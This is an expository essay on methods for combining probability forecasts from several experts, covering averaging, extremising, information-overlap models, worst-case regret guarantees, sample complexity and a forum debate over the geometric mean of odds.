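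Averaging fails partly because we kept the weights fixed. Expert C thought the event most probable, so C also gave the evidence the highest probability. If we multiply each expert's weight by the probability they gave the evidence, then rescale the weights to sum to 1, they become 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57. The average of the updated probabilities is then 43%, the same as when we pool before updating. This reweighting makes sense if we believe one of the experts is right but don't know which.

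A rule that treats the experts equally and keeps unanimous opinions cannot satisfy both axioms, because the first forces it to be the plain average, which is not externally Bayesian. Copying expert A and ignoring the other two satisfies both, even if A knows nothing about the subject. Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't make a rule accurate, since they require pooled probabilities to be consistent with one another but don't involve the target. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, object that rules chosen by axioms are rarely the right way to combine forecasts once one specifies what the experts know.

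### When experts know different things

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) begins with what the experts know. In its example, a basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two people each see it land heads once. Since heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, each person gives a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed.

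If two forecasters both report 2/3 after seeing the same toss, the right combined probability is 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the odds double twice, from 1 to 4, and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which answer is right.

This example also shows a weakness in an argument Pettigrew makes for averaging. The argument is that if the pooled forecast is not a weighted average of the experts' forecasts, there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate. Both people in the example would expect 2/3 to have a smaller squared error than 4/5, but each knows about only one toss. Someone who knew about both would expect 4/5 to do better. For a single event, the argument also gives no reason to prefer any one of 1%, 1.3% and 7%, because every number from 0.1% to 20% is a weighted average of the three forecasts for some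 set of weights.

The reasoning about separate tosses works for any number of experts who start from the same prior probability and then see evidence that is independent given whether the event occurs. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by that expert's odds divided by the prior odds. Multiplying these factors together gives

combined odds = prior odds × Πᵢ (odds of expert i / prior odds).

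For experts A, B and C, the answer depends enormously on the prior.

| Prior that all three started from | Right combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72% |
| 1% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Suppose experts A, B and C forecast 0.1%, 1% and 20%. With a prior of 0.1%, A has learned nothing, B's evidence has raised the odds about tenfold, and C's has raised them about 250-fold. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, together it raises the odds about 2,500-fold. With a prior of 10%, A and B have both found strong evidence against the event, and C has found weak evidence for it. If instead one expert knows everything the others know and more, the right answer is that expert's forecast.

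### Why averages are too cautious

*Extremising* means moving a pooled forecast away from a central value. The derivation below shows that this value should be the *base rate*, the share of similar events that happen, although forecasters often use 50%.

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated forecasts with variances V₁ and V₂ and covariance C. Since a calibrated forecast's covariance with the target equals its own variance, the average p̄ has

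Cov(p̄, Y) = (V₁ + V₂) / 2 and Var(p̄) = (V₁ + V₂ + 2C) / 4.

The first exceeds the second by D/4, where D is again the variance of the difference between the forecasts. To minimise squared error, one should multiply the distance between the average and the base rate by

Cov(p̄, Y) / Var(p̄) = 1 + D / (4 Var(p̄)).

This factor is above 1 whenever the forecasts differ. Each forecaster stays near the base rate because of what they don't know, but the other forecaster knows some of it. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that an average of different calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate for any number of forecasters and any positive weights. The result also covers forecasts of quantities such as GDP.

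For example, suppose both variances are 0.02 and the covariance is 0.01. Then D is 0.02, the variance of the average is 0.015, and the factor is 1.33. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% should rise to about 33%. Satopää and Ungar use the same base rate and average forecast to warn against moving every forecast below 50% towards zero, which would be the wrong direction here.

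We can calculate this factor from a long list of forecasts, but we need resolved questions to check whether the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose both forecasters always go twice as far from the base rate as they should. D and the variance of the average both quadruple, so the formula still gives 1.33. But the right factor is now 0.67, which moves the average towards the base rate instead of away from it.

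### Estimating how much the information overlaps

Satopää and colleagues also developed a model that estimates from the forecasts how much information the experts share. In the model, an event happens if the sum of many small pieces of evidence, some for it and some against it, is positive. Each of N forecasters sees a fraction δ of the evidence, and any two share a fraction λ of what they see.

The model converts each probability to a z-score, the point on the normal curve that has that much probability below it. It then averages the z-scores, multiplies the average by

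γ × √((1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ),

and converts the result back to a probability. If the forecasters share all their information, λ is 1 and so is the multiplier. Less overlap means a larger multiplier.

Experts A, B and C have z-scores of −3.09, −2.33 and −0.84, whose average corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. If each expert sees a fifth of the evidence, the pooled probability is 1.2% with an overlap of 90%, and 0.04% with an overlap of 50%. The 0.04% is lower than any of the three forecasts because the model's prior is 50%, so each forecast counts as evidence against the event. That prior would be hard to defend for human extinction.

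In most earlier work on extremising, researchers chose the amount that gave the best scores on questions with known outcomes. Satopää and colleagues instead estimate δ and λ for each question from the forecasts alone. A forecast far from 50% suggests that the forecaster knows a lot, and similar forecasts suggest shared information. The method assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, and correcting miscalibrated ones takes a fairly long record of past outcomes.

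The researchers tested the model on 123 political questions from the Good Judgment Project, each answered by 17 to 34 superforecasters. The model had a Brier score of 0.123 without using any outcomes to set its parameters, compared with 0.132 for the plain average and 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds. The gain is encouraging but small, and superforecasters are unusually likely to be well calibrated. With only three forecasts of one event, the estimates of δ and λ would be very uncertain.

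### Guarantees for the worst case

If we don't know how the experts' information overlaps, we can look for a rule that does reasonably well whatever the overlap is. We compare each rule with an ideal forecaster who knows the prior, sees all the evidence the experts saw, and knows how it relates to the event. A rule's *regret* is its expected squared error minus the ideal forecaster's. This equals the average squared difference between the two forecasts, because the ideal forecaster's error is uncorrelated with both of them.

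Without restrictions, no useful guarantee is possible. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which a fair coin is tossed twice, two experts each see a different toss, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Both experts always say 50%, but someone who saw both tosses would know whether the event happened. A rule that receives only the two forecasts can't do better than 50%, which gives a regret of 0.25.

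Arieli and colleagues (2018) studied two restricted cases. In one, the experts' evidence is independent once we know the true state of the world, and in the other, one expert knows everything the other knows. They assumed that the state determines whether the event happens. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) also allows the state to set only the event's probability. For example, weather conditions might make the probability of rain either 30% or 70%, and the person combining the forecasts doesn't know those two numbers.

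The table gives the smallest worst-case regret that any rule for two experts can achieve. Where the exact value is unknown, the table gives a range that contains it.

| The experts' information | State determines the event | State sets an unknown probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent given the state | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 0.0234 to 0.0255 |
| One expert knows all that the other knows | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
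| No restriction | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the independent case, Arieli and colleagues gave a rule with regret of at most 0.0260. Chen and colleagues lower this bound to 0.0226 with a simple formula that adds up weighted log odds. When the state sets an unknown probability, a version of the same formula has regret of at most 0.0255, while the earlier rules they tested all have regret above 0.03.

These guarantees are too weak for rare events. A regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical distance of 16 percentage points from the ideal forecast. If the prior probability of an event is 1%, always forecasting 0% has an expected squared error of 0.01. Its regret is therefore at most 0.01, so a forecaster could meet the guarantee while ignoring the experts.

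Neyman and Roughgarden avoid this problem by measuring performance as a ratio. They take the amount by which a rule reduces expected squared error, compared with always forecasting the prior, and divide it by the reduction that the ideal forecaster would achieve. Their main condition, *projective substitutes*, is roughly that an additional expert's information is worth less the more information one already has. The two coin tosses violate it because each toss is worthless without the other.

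| Rule for three experts | Guaranteed share of the ideal reduction |
|---|---|
| Follow a randomly chosen expert | 33% |
| Plain average | 52% |
| Best possible rule if the prior is unknown | At most 56% |
| Average, moved away from a known prior | 60% |

So the plain average is close to the best possible rule for someone who has only the forecasts, and knowing the prior helps more than any further refinement of the rule. The guarantee applies on average over everything the experts might have seen, so when the three forecasts are 0.1%, 1% and 20%, their average of 7.0% may still be a poor answer. Like the minimax weights for GDP, the guarantee also depends on which possibilities one allows.

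### How many outcomes would be enough?

Outcomes would help, but perhaps less than one would expect. Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, ask how many resolved questions are needed to learn the best way to combine forecasts. Each question comes with a forecast from every expert and an outcome, and all the questions are drawn from the same unknown distribution. The benchmark is the best possible use of the forecasts alone, without the evidence behind them.

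Suppose there are n experts, each of whom can receive m different signals, and we want an expected squared distance of at most ε from the best rule. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Lin and Chen prove that this takes at least

mⁿ⁻² / ε

resolved questions in the worst case, and that mⁿ/ε² are enough. Each additional expert therefore multiplies the lower limit by m. With ten possible signals and ε at 0.01, the expression is 1,000 for three experts and 10 billion for ten.

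The number is so large because the experts' signals may be related in any way, and the best rule may need to treat every combination of forecasts differently. Ordinary combination weights are much easier to estimate, because ten forecasts need only ten weights. If the signals are independent given the outcome, the best rule is the formula for combined odds above, and the only unknown is the prior. About 1/ε² resolved questions are then enough, however many experts there are.

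### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

People who make and combine forecasts have argued about these rules in online forums, where the geometric mean of odds is popular. One forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues that it is never the right rule. In its main example, exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each outcome gives three probabilities of 32.5%, which add up to 97.5%. Rescaling them to one third each would fix the total, but the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

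The post defends averaging for cases in which one expert has taken all the evidence into account, but we don't know which one. It also argues that averages are harder to distort. If expert A said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the average would stay at about 7.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.3% to about 0.014%. If A said zero, it would fall to zero. Supporters of the geometric mean see this sensitivity as an advantage because a careful expert needs strong evidence to give such a low number, so which side is right depends on how careful the experts are.

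A commenter on the post described a simulation in which averaging log odds did better. The probability of an event drifts up and down as news arrives, and each expert checks it once, at a random moment. Experts who check later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives those forecasts more influence, which helps even though nobody knows who checked last.

Results from real questions also tend to favour log odds. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, another forum post, compares several rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All the rules in this table give more weight to recent forecasts, and the last two extremise by a factor based on Neyman and Roughgarden's theory.

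| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Average of log odds | 0.116 |
| Average of log odds, moved away from 50% | 0.111 |
| Average of log odds, moved away from 36% | 0.106 |

The last rule has an unfair advantage, because 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes". The choice of weights for the forecasters mattered even more than the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds. Without extra weight on recent forecasts, the average of log odds scored 0.130, worse than the recency-weighted average of probabilities.

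Neyman commented that the theory concerns forecasts of quantities, and that it is unclear what the prior means for a group's log odds. Neyman also suggested extremising less when forecasts are similar, because the forecasters probably share more information.

As with the extinction forecasts, the result for experts A, B and C depends on the starting point. With a factor of 1.73, the theory's recommended value for large groups, moving their average log odds away from 50% gives 0.06%, away from 1% gives 1.7%, and away from 0.1% gives 8.4%. One commenter proposed estimating the starting point by asking well-calibrated people who know little about the subject. They could be asked even about events that never resolve, but nobody could check their calibration on such events.

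Other commenters objected to searching for a formula at all. Suppose nine people put a probability at one in 100 million and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The average is about 1%, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. If the question is whether a lottery ticket will win, the tenth person has made a mistake and the average is far too high.

But the question could be whether, within a year, you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people may have calculated how rarely such a sequence would appear by chance, while the tenth looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. Then even the average is too low. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both. To choose between 1.3% and 7.0% for the three experts, we would need to find out why C said 20%.
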